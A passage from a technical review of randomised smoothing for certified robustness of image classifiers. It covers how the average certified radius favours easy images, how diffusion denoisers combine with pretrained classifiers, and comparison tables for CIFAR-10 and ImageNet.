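With ten classes, this is less of a problem. A constant classifier on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 1$ has an ACR of 0.381, because a tenth of the images receive the maximum radius of 3.81. It would need about $5 \times 10^{15}$ samples per image to reach SmoothAdv's 0.790, and SmoothAdv's own score would also rise with that many samples. But stability training did collapse at $\sigma = 1.0$ in the consistency experiments, and the resulting model had 10.0% accuracy at every listed radius and the same ACR of 0.381. This was 70% of the 0.542 scored in the same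 experiments by Gaussian augmentation, which had 47% clean accuracy.

### Effects on easy and hard images

Sun and colleagues compared the distribution of $p_A$ over the CIFAR-10 test images for each training method. Every robust method left more images with $p_A$ near 1 and more with $p_A$ near 0 than Gaussian augmentation did. Gaussian augmentation had the most images with $p_A$ above 0.5, and it still had the most at thresholds up to about 0.65, which corresponds to a radius of about $0.39\sigma$. ImageNet models showed the same pattern.

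SmoothAdv fits this description. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 7.9, 3.4 and 7.8 percentage points lower than that of Gaussian augmentation at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. On ImageNet, it was 1.4, 3.6 and 3.3 points lower. In return, the share of CIFAR-10 images it certified at radius 1.0 with $\sigma = 0.5$ was 10 points higher.

Part of the movement towards zero does not matter to a user, because an image whose $p_A$ falls from 0.3 to 0.1 was probably misclassified before and still is. The drops that matter are those from just above one half to below it, and these already show up in the clean accuracy. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that scores well on average but never learns certain difficult faces. The distribution of $p_A$ alone cannot show whether SmoothAdv's lost accuracy is similarly concentrated in particular kinds of image.

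Sun and colleagues estimated how much images with $p_A$ above and below 0.5 influence training by measuring the average size of the weight gradient on each group. The table gives the ratio for CIFAR-10 models at $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Training | Gradient on easy images divided by gradient on hard images | ACR |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Consistency | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| SmoothMix | 0.99 | 0.74 |
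| SmoothAdv | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| CAT-RS | 4.28 | 0.76 |

All the robust methods shift weight towards easy images, CAT-RS by far the most. SmoothAdv weights easy and hard images equally. The ratio does not predict ACR closely, since consistency regularisation has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv but a higher ACR.

Sun and colleagues conclude that average certified radius (ACR) has biased the development of training methods. They reviewed 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these modified the base model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those ten based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius. SmoothAdv appeared in 2019, before anyone used ACR, so the metric could not have biased its design. SmoothAdv gives up accuracy on hard images because it trains for robustness at a distance, and it loses less accuracy when the attack radius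 is smaller.

The sacrifice is not inevitable either. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet results for $\sigma = 1.0$, CAT-RS matches the 43.6% clean accuracy of Gaussian augmentation and has higher certified accuracy at all other listed radii.

### Raising the score by neglecting hard images

If the ACR mainly rewards easy images, a method that openly concentrates on them should score well. Sun and colleagues tested this with three changes to Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10:

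- **Discarding.** After 60 or 70 epochs, they removed every training image with $p_A$ below 0.4 or 0.5. This left 91%, 80% and 58% of the images at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.
- **Reweighting.** They showed images with a larger estimated radius to the network more often.
- **Attacking the noise.** They moved each noise vector by a few gradient steps until the base classifier made a mistake, while keeping the vector's length unchanged. If the classifier was already wrong, they left the noise as it was, so the attack affects mostly easy images.

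The combination achieved the highest ACR of any method in their comparison. The separate results show where the gain comes from:

| Training | Noise level 0.25 | Noise level 0.5 | Noise level 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.534 |
| Discarding | 0.515 | 0.627 | 0.665 |
| Discarding and reweighting | 0.523 | 0.672 | 0.736 |
| Attacking the noise | 0.537 | 0.701 | 0.690 |
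| Discarding and attacking | 0.550 | 0.731 | 0.771 |
| Reweighting and attacking | 0.554 | 0.741 | 0.818 |
| All three | 0.564 | 0.760 | 0.844 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.544 | 0.684 | 0.790 |

Discarding hard images raises the ACR considerably, but it stays below SmoothAdv's at every noise level, even with reweighting. Every combination that beats SmoothAdv includes the attack. Combining the attack with reweighting beats SmoothAdv at all three noise levels without discarding any images.

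The attack on the noise closely resembles SmoothAdv with one noise draw. Both methods start from a noisy image and search nearby for one that the base classifier gets wrong. The attack's step counts and step sizes let it move the image by at most 0.75 to 2, similar to SmoothAdv's attack radii. Keeping the noise at its original length restricts the attack little in 3,072 dimensions, because almost every direction is still available. The experiment therefore supports the claim that neglecting hard images raises the ACR, but it also shows that much of the gain comes from adversarial training on noisy images.

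At noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5, discarding images kept clean accuracy within 0.3 points of Gaussian augmentation and raised certified accuracy at every positive radius. Many of the removed images probably contributed little to training under that much noise. At $\sigma = 1.0$, where discarding removed 42% of the training images, clean accuracy fell from 51.5% to 46.8%.

On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues left out the reweighting. Their method had an average certified radius of 0.529, 0.842 and 1.042 at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, about the same as SmoothAdv's 0.532, 0.824 and 1.040.

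### Measures to use instead

Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of $p_A$, estimated with many samples. One model is then better than another only if, for every threshold between 0.5 and 1, it has at least as many images with $p_A$ above that threshold. This comparison holds for any sample size. Readers can also use the distribution to calculate certified accuracy for a smaller sample size without running the network again. For example, with 100 samples, $\sigma = 1$ and a failure rate of 0.01, a certificate of radius 0.5 requires $p_A$ of about 0.81. Sun and colleagues' combined method reaches this on 31.6% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 36.5% certified at the same radius with 100,000 samples and a failure rate of 0.001.

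Many methods cannot be ranked against each other by this strict standard. CAT-RS is better than SmoothAdv at $\sigma = 0.25$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, SmoothAdv classifies more images correctly but CAT-RS certifies more images at large radii, so neither is better at every radius.

Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, a simpler measure for when everyone certifies with the same number of samples. Salman and colleagues had already reported their results this way. The table gives this measure for CIFAR-10, taking the best over noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The last row comes from the full set of models that Salman and colleagues trained, and the other rows come from the evaluation by Sun and colleagues.

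| Training | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 50% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
| MACER | 56% | 34% | 24% | 19% |
| Consistency | 58% | 36% | 23% | 17% |
| SmoothMix | 57% | 38% | 26% | 19% |
| CAT-RS | 59% | 39% | 27% | 19% |
| Sun and colleagues, all three changes | 59% | 39% | 29% | 21% |
| SmoothAdv, one model per noise level | 57% | 34% | 24% | 18% |
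| SmoothAdv, best of all models | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |

When its settings are chosen separately for each radius, SmoothAdv is within about a point of CAT-RS at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, and ahead of it at 1.5. This comparison favors SmoothAdv, because its best results were picked on the test set from far more models than the other methods had. But the consistency paper certified one of these SmoothAdv models on the full test set and found 37% at radius 1.0 and 29% at 1.5, so luck alone does not explain the high figures at those radii. Most of the lead that later methods have over SmoothAdv in the ACR table disappears when the user tunes the attack for a fixed radius. This tuning lowers clean accuracy, however. The SmoothAdv model certified on the full test set classifies 53% of clean images correctly, compared with 62% for CAT-RS at the same noise level.

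## Pretrained denoisers and the place of adversarial training beside them

All the training methods described so far teach the base classifier to recognise noisy images. The alternative is to remove the noise from each copy before passing it to a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach so that the owner or user of an existing classifier could get certificates without retraining it.

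### A denoiser in front of a fixed classifier

Let $D$ be a network that removes Gaussian noise and $C$ an ordinary classifier. Denoised smoothing uses the two together as the base classifier:

$$f(x+\varepsilon) = C\left(D(x+\varepsilon)\right).$$

The certificate needs no new proof, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any function from images to classes. An attacker still changes the image before the noise is added, and $D$ acts as the first layers of $f$. $D$ only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, not the attacker's perturbation. Earlier defences tried to filter out adversarial perturbations, but stronger attacks defeated them.

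Salman, Sun and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level and tried two losses. The first was the squared difference between the clean image and the denoised one. The second, called the stability loss, was the cross-entropy between $C$'s label for the clean image and its prediction for the denoised image. The stability loss gave better certificates on CIFAR-10, since a denoiser can reconstruct most pixels well and still lose the details that $C$ relies on. Training with it requires gradients through $C$, which a customer of a commercial service cannot get, so for that case they trained the denoiser against substitute classifiers.

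On ImageNet at radius 0.5, an ordinary ResNet-50 had 4% certified accuracy without a denoiser, 33% with a denoiser trained through the classifier, and 31% with one trained on substitute classifiers. A ResNet-50 trained with Gaussian augmentation reached 52%. Denoised smoothing avoided retraining the classifier but gave much lower certified accuracy.

### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Diffusion models can serve as ready-made denoisers. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a published diffusion model in front of a published classifier without any further training.

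The only technical step is to match the two descriptions of noise. At step $t$ of its schedule, a diffusion model receives

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon', \qquad \varepsilon' \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. Randomised smoothing produces $x$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying that noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ gives exactly the form above if

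$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}.$$

One therefore looks up the step that satisfies this equation, rescales the noisy image and runs the model once. These diffusion models use pixel values from $-1$ to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1, which doubles all distances. A noise level of 0.5 on the usual scale is 1 on the model's scale, so the right step has $\alpha_t = 0.5$.

A diffusion model generates an image in hundreds of steps, adding a little fresh noise after each. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step works better for classification than the full process. The single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, while the full process adds sharp details that may belong to another class, which they call hallucination. A deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise, did better than the single step. At $\sigma = 1.0$ on CIFAR-10, it raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy on denoised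 images from 36% to 54%, but it runs the diffusion model 35 times for every noisy copy.

Training on many noise levels also makes diffusion models better denoisers. When CIFAR-10 images with noise at $\sigma = 0.5$ were denoised and then passed to a fixed classifier, its accuracy was 60% with a denoiser trained only on that noise level and 72% with one trained on the full range.

On ImageNet, the combination certified 71.1% of test images at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. Its certified accuracy was 54.3% at radius 1.0, 38.1% at 1.5, 29.5% at 2.0 and 13.1% at 3.0, and its advantage shrinks as the radius grows. Carlini and colleagues say their method beats all earlier ones up to radius 2, but their table shows an ensemble method, DRT, slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. At 3.0, DRT reaches 23.4% and SmoothAdv 20%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that hallucination under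 heavy noise causes the shortfall. Sampling may also explain part of it at 3.0, because they used 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image instead of the usual 100,000. At $\sigma = 1.0$, certifying a radius of 3.0 with 10,000 copies allows at most three wrong votes, whereas 100,000 copies allow about one in 1,000.

### What the denoiser, the classifier and the data contribute

Carlini and colleagues changed the denoiser, the classifier and the training data at once. They separated the effects only on CIFAR-10, where they used two classifiers. One was a Wide ResNet trained, like the diffusion model, on CIFAR-10 alone. The other was a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger labelled dataset. Fine-tuning here means training the classifier further on denoised images while keeping the denoiser fixed.

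| Base classifier | Outside data | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom denoiser (2020), ResNet-110 | no | 56.0% | 41.0% | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| Diffusion model, Wide ResNet | no | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Diffusion model, ViT | yes | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Diffusion model, Wide ResNet, fine-tuned | no | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
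| Diffusion model, ViT, fine-tuned | yes | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| SmoothAdv, ResNet-110 | no | 67.4% | 57.6% | 47.8% | 38.3% |

(The SmoothAdv row covers noise levels of 0.25 and above, which is why it is lower at radius 0.25 than the 73% that Salman and colleagues reached with their best model.)

At radius 0.5, the change from the custom denoiser to a diffusion model accounts for most of a 15-point gain, although the classifier also grew. Replacing the Wide ResNet with the ViT adds 7 points, but the ViT has more than twice as many parameters and much more training data, so it is unclear which of the two matters. Fine-tuning the Wide ResNet adds 8 points without any outside data. Much of the ViT's advantage therefore seems to come from classifying denoised images better despite their odd appearance, which a smaller network can learn to do.

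Without fine-tuning or outside data, the diffusion method has lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv at every radius in the table except 0.25. With fine-tuning, it has higher certified accuracy at radii up to 0.75.

No such breakdown exists for the 71% on ImageNet. The diffusion model there has 552 million parameters and the classifier, BEiT-large, has 305 million, while SmoothAdv's ResNet-50 has about 26 million. BEiT-large was also trained on more data than ImageNet and classifies 88.6% of clean images correctly. SmoothAdv's best ImageNet model certifies 56% at radius 0.5. The system that leads it by 15 points is therefore 33 times as large as SmoothAdv's network, which was trained from scratch. The lead shows that SmoothAdv is no longer needed for good certificates at small radii. Testing whether denoising beats adversarial training would require applying SmoothAdv to a classifier of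 similar size and pretraining, which none of the papers discussed here does.

### Training against the denoiser's worst errors

Fine-tuning on denoised images opened the way for adversarial training to return. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, start from the error the denoiser leaves behind. A diffusion model estimates the noise and subtracts it. If the true noise is $\sigma\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ now a standard Gaussian vector, and the model's estimate is $\sigma\hat\varepsilon$, the classifier receives

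$$D(x+\sigma\varepsilon) = x + \sigma(\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon).$$

The classifier's inputs therefore differ systematically from the clean photographs it was trained on, which is known as covariate shift. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised versions grew steadily with $\sigma$.

Fine-tuning on random noise draws exposes the classifier to typical errors of this kind. Hedayatnia and colleagues train it on the worst ones instead:

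$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sup_\varepsilon \; -\log C_\phi\left(D(x+\sigma\varepsilon)\right)_y\right],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the classifier's weights. The denoiser does not change. The adversary controls the noise vector and leaves the photograph alone. Taken literally, the supremum would allow noise that turns one picture into another, so the training only searches near a random draw. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it takes a single gradient step through the classifier and the denoiser, which moves every entry of $\varepsilon$ by 0.1 or 0.05, respectively.

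This method is much closer to SmoothAdv than its description suggests. The denoiser's input is $x+\sigma\varepsilon$, so changing $\varepsilon$ by $\Delta$ moves the noisy image by $\sigma\Delta$. The method therefore attacks the base classifier $C(D(\cdot))$ at a noisy image, as SmoothAdv does with one noise draw. It differs in the shape of the step and in keeping the first half of the network frozen. For CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, the step moves the noisy image by about 2.8, somewhat more than SmoothAdv's largest attack radius of 2. The earlier argument from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality therefore also applies here.

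The CIFAR-10 results below use a ResNet-110 behind the diffusion model, with the best of three noise levels at each radius.

| Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% | 9.0% | 3.6% |
| Random noise | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 30.2% | 23.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% | 36.0% | 27.2% |

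The ImageNet classifier is BEiT-v2 base, with 87 million parameters.

| Fine-tuning on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 23% | 13% |
| Random noise | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| Adversarial noise | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 29% |

Adversarial noise adds 4 to 6 points on CIFAR-10 from radius 0.5 onwards, and 1 to 7 points on ImageNet. Random-noise fine-tuning had already added more at most radii. With only 500 CIFAR-10 and 100 ImageNet test images, the standard errors are about 2 and 5 points, so the ImageNet gains at individual radii are weak evidence, though all of them are positive.

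On CIFAR-10, even the random-noise version certifies 42.8% at radius 1.0, compared with 36.4% for the larger fine-tuned Wide ResNet of Carlini and colleagues. That gap is about three standard errors, so something besides the adversarial step probably raises these scores. The difference between the last two rows of each table is therefore better evidence for the method than a comparison with other papers.

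### Selecting images that survived denoising

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, address the opposite risk, that the denoiser turns a dog into a cat and the classifier is then wrongly trained to call it a dog. Their method, FT-CADIS, makes several denoised copies of each training image (four on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet) and applies the cross-entropy loss only to the copies that the current classifier labels correctly. If the classifier gets all of them wrong, the method keeps the copy closest to the true class.

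FT-CADIS combines a pretrained denoiser with adversarial training by adding an adversarial loss. When the classifier labels every denoised copy of an image correctly, PGD perturbs each copy, usually by at most 0.25, to push its prediction away from the average over the copies. The classifier then trains on the worst result. Because the attack perturbs the denoiser's output, it needs no gradients through the diffusion model, but it may produce images that the denoiser would never output.

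An experiment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at $\sigma = 1.0$ separates the two ideas:

| Fine-tuning loss | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all copies | 54.4% | 39.3% | 28.1% | 17.3% |
| With the adversarial loss | 52.4% | 40.4% | 31.2% | 21.9% |
| With the adversarial loss and selected copies | 48.1% | 40.6% | 32.5% | 23.7% |
| As above, but attacking every image | 11.2% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

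Most of the gain at radii 1.0 and 1.5 comes from the adversarial loss. Selecting copies for the cross-entropy loss adds only 1 or 2 points at those radii and lowers clean accuracy by 4 points. But training collapses unless the attacks are restricted to selected images.

On the full CIFAR-10 test set, FT-CADIS certified 80.3%, 68.4%, 54.5% and 39.9% at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it certified 71.9%, 60.1%, 45.8% and 39.4% at radii 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The ImageNet result at radius 2.0 is 10 points higher than that of Carlini and colleagues. The FT-CADIS classifier was less than a third as large as theirs, but it had been trained on LAION-2B, a very large set of captioned web images, so the comparison again doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. On ImageNet, fine-tuning updated only 0.9 million parameters, in small matrices added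 to the frozen network.

A smaller test allows a fairer comparison with SmoothAdv because both methods use a ResNet-110 classifier, although FT-CADIS also uses a diffusion denoiser that adds 50 million parameters. At $\sigma = 0.5$, FT-CADIS had 69% clean accuracy and 38% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. SmoothAdv's best ResNet-110 models match that certified accuracy, but their clean accuracy is in the fifties.

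### Adapting the denoising or the noise level

Two papers from 2025 change the smoothing procedure and use no adversarial training. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) starts from pure noise and runs 20 diffusion steps, mixing a little of the real image into the model's current guess at each step. Each mixing step also adds noise, which limits how much it reveals about the image. A privacy filter, a tool from differential privacy, tracks the total information revealed and stops the mixing before it exceeds what one noisy copy at level $\sigma$ would reveal. The usual formula for the certified radius then applies.

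On 250 ImageNet images, this helped only under heavy noise. The share of images with a correct certificate of any size rose from 38.4% with single-step denoising to 46.8% at $\sigma = 1.5$, and from 26.8% to 32.0% at $\sigma = 2.0$. At $\sigma = 1.0$ it fell from 62.0% to 60.4%. These figures use a majority vote over five denoised images for each noise draw. DensePure, an earlier method that also uses multi-step denoising and a majority vote, came within three images of the new method at the two higher noise levels. Shpilevskiy and colleagues report no accuracies at positive radii, so their results cannot be ranked with the others.

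*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the noise level $\sigma$ depend on the image. Doing this naively would break the certificate, because an attacker could move the image to a point where the classifier uses a different $\sigma$ and the votes follow a different distribution. The paper proves that if $\sigma$ is constant within distance $R_\sigma$ of the image, and the ordinary certificate at that noise level has radius $R_c$, the prediction is stable within $\min(R_\sigma, R_c)$.

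To obtain $R_\sigma$, they choose the noise level with a second smoothed classifier. A small network picks 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for each noisy copy of the input, and CERTIFY gives the radius within which the smoothed prediction holds. Another run of CERTIFY certifies the label. Each run gets half of the permitted failure rate, and together they take about 60% more time than ordinary smoothing.

On ImageNet, choosing between noise levels of 0.5 and 1.0, the method certified 60.6%, 48.0%, 33.6% and 17.0% at radii 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. It beat Multiscale, an earlier method with a variable noise level, by 3 to 7 points at the first three radii but was 8 points worse at the last. In the same evaluation, the plain diffusion method with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.5 certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at the first three radii and 0% at 2.0. An adaptive noise level therefore gives some certificates at the largest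 radius but loses 1 to 4 points at the smaller radii. This suits a user who has to deploy a single classifier for all radii.

The noise selector is trained with consistency regularisation, without an attack. It can also route each image to one of several expert classifiers, one for each noise level. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the expert for $\sigma = 1.0$ was a model that the same group had trained by attacking the noise, so adversarial training can supply part of such a system.

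### Cheaper certification

A large denoiser makes certification much slower. Jang and colleagues needed about four minutes on eight GPUs to certify each ImageNet image, even with only 10,000 noisy copies per image. That is well over 100 times as much GPU time per copy as Cohen and colleagues needed with a ResNet-50 on an older GPU.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, run the classifier once instead of on the noisy copies. They treat the effect of noise on its features as approximately linear and derive an approximate Gaussian distribution for the class scores. A formula converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities. Sampling from it takes little compute, and the share of samples in which class A has the highest probability replaces the vote share $p_A$. They report certification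 nearly ten times as fast on standard hardware, and up to 494 times as fast on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

The method of Lin and colleagues certifies ordinary classifiers, so it aims to replace special training of any kind, whether adversarial or with noise. But CERTIFY computes its confidence interval from the network's own predictions, while this method uses samples from a linear approximation. The approximation is accurate for small changes to the input, and smoothing noise is not small. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification, but a guarantee as strong as CERTIFY's would have to bound the approximation error as well as the sampling error.

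Another way to save time is to settle for a weaker guarantee. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) certifies that the system will reject an attacked image, but not that it will label the image correctly. Adversarial training helps here too, cutting one detector's false-alarm rate on clean CIFAR-10 images from 93.6% to 32.2% at an attack radius of 0.5.

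### The highest certified accuracies

The next two tables, starting with ImageNet, compare the main methods at each radius. For methods that use a fixed noise level, each entry uses the best level for that radius.

| ImageNet | Attack in training | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | yes | 56% | 45% | 38% | 28% | 20% |
| Carlini and colleagues | no | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
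| Jang and colleagues | yes | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | yes | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |
| Sun, Mao and Vechev | no | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – |

| CIFAR-10 | Attack in training | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | yes | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| SmoothAdv with extra images | yes | 81% | 63% | 40% | 30% | 19% |
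| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | no | 79.3% | 65.5% | 36.4% | – | – |
| Jang and colleagues | yes | 80.3% | 68.4% | 39.9% | 24.2% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | yes | 69.6% | 62.8% | 46.6% | 36.0% | 27.2% |

At every radius, the highest figure among these methods comes from a model trained with some form of attack. On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures throughout, but they used 100 test images, so their lead over Jang and colleagues is within the margin of error at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. The figures from Jang and colleagues are more dependable because they come from ten times as many images.

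At small radii on ImageNet, adversarial training has contributed little to the progress since 2019. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 56% to 71% with pretrained models and no adversarial training, and has risen only slightly since. On CIFAR-10, a small SmoothAdv network trained with extra images still matches the much larger denoised systems at radius 0.25. At radius 1.5 it outperforms FT-CADIS, and only the adversarial-noise method, which was evaluated on 500 test images, does better.
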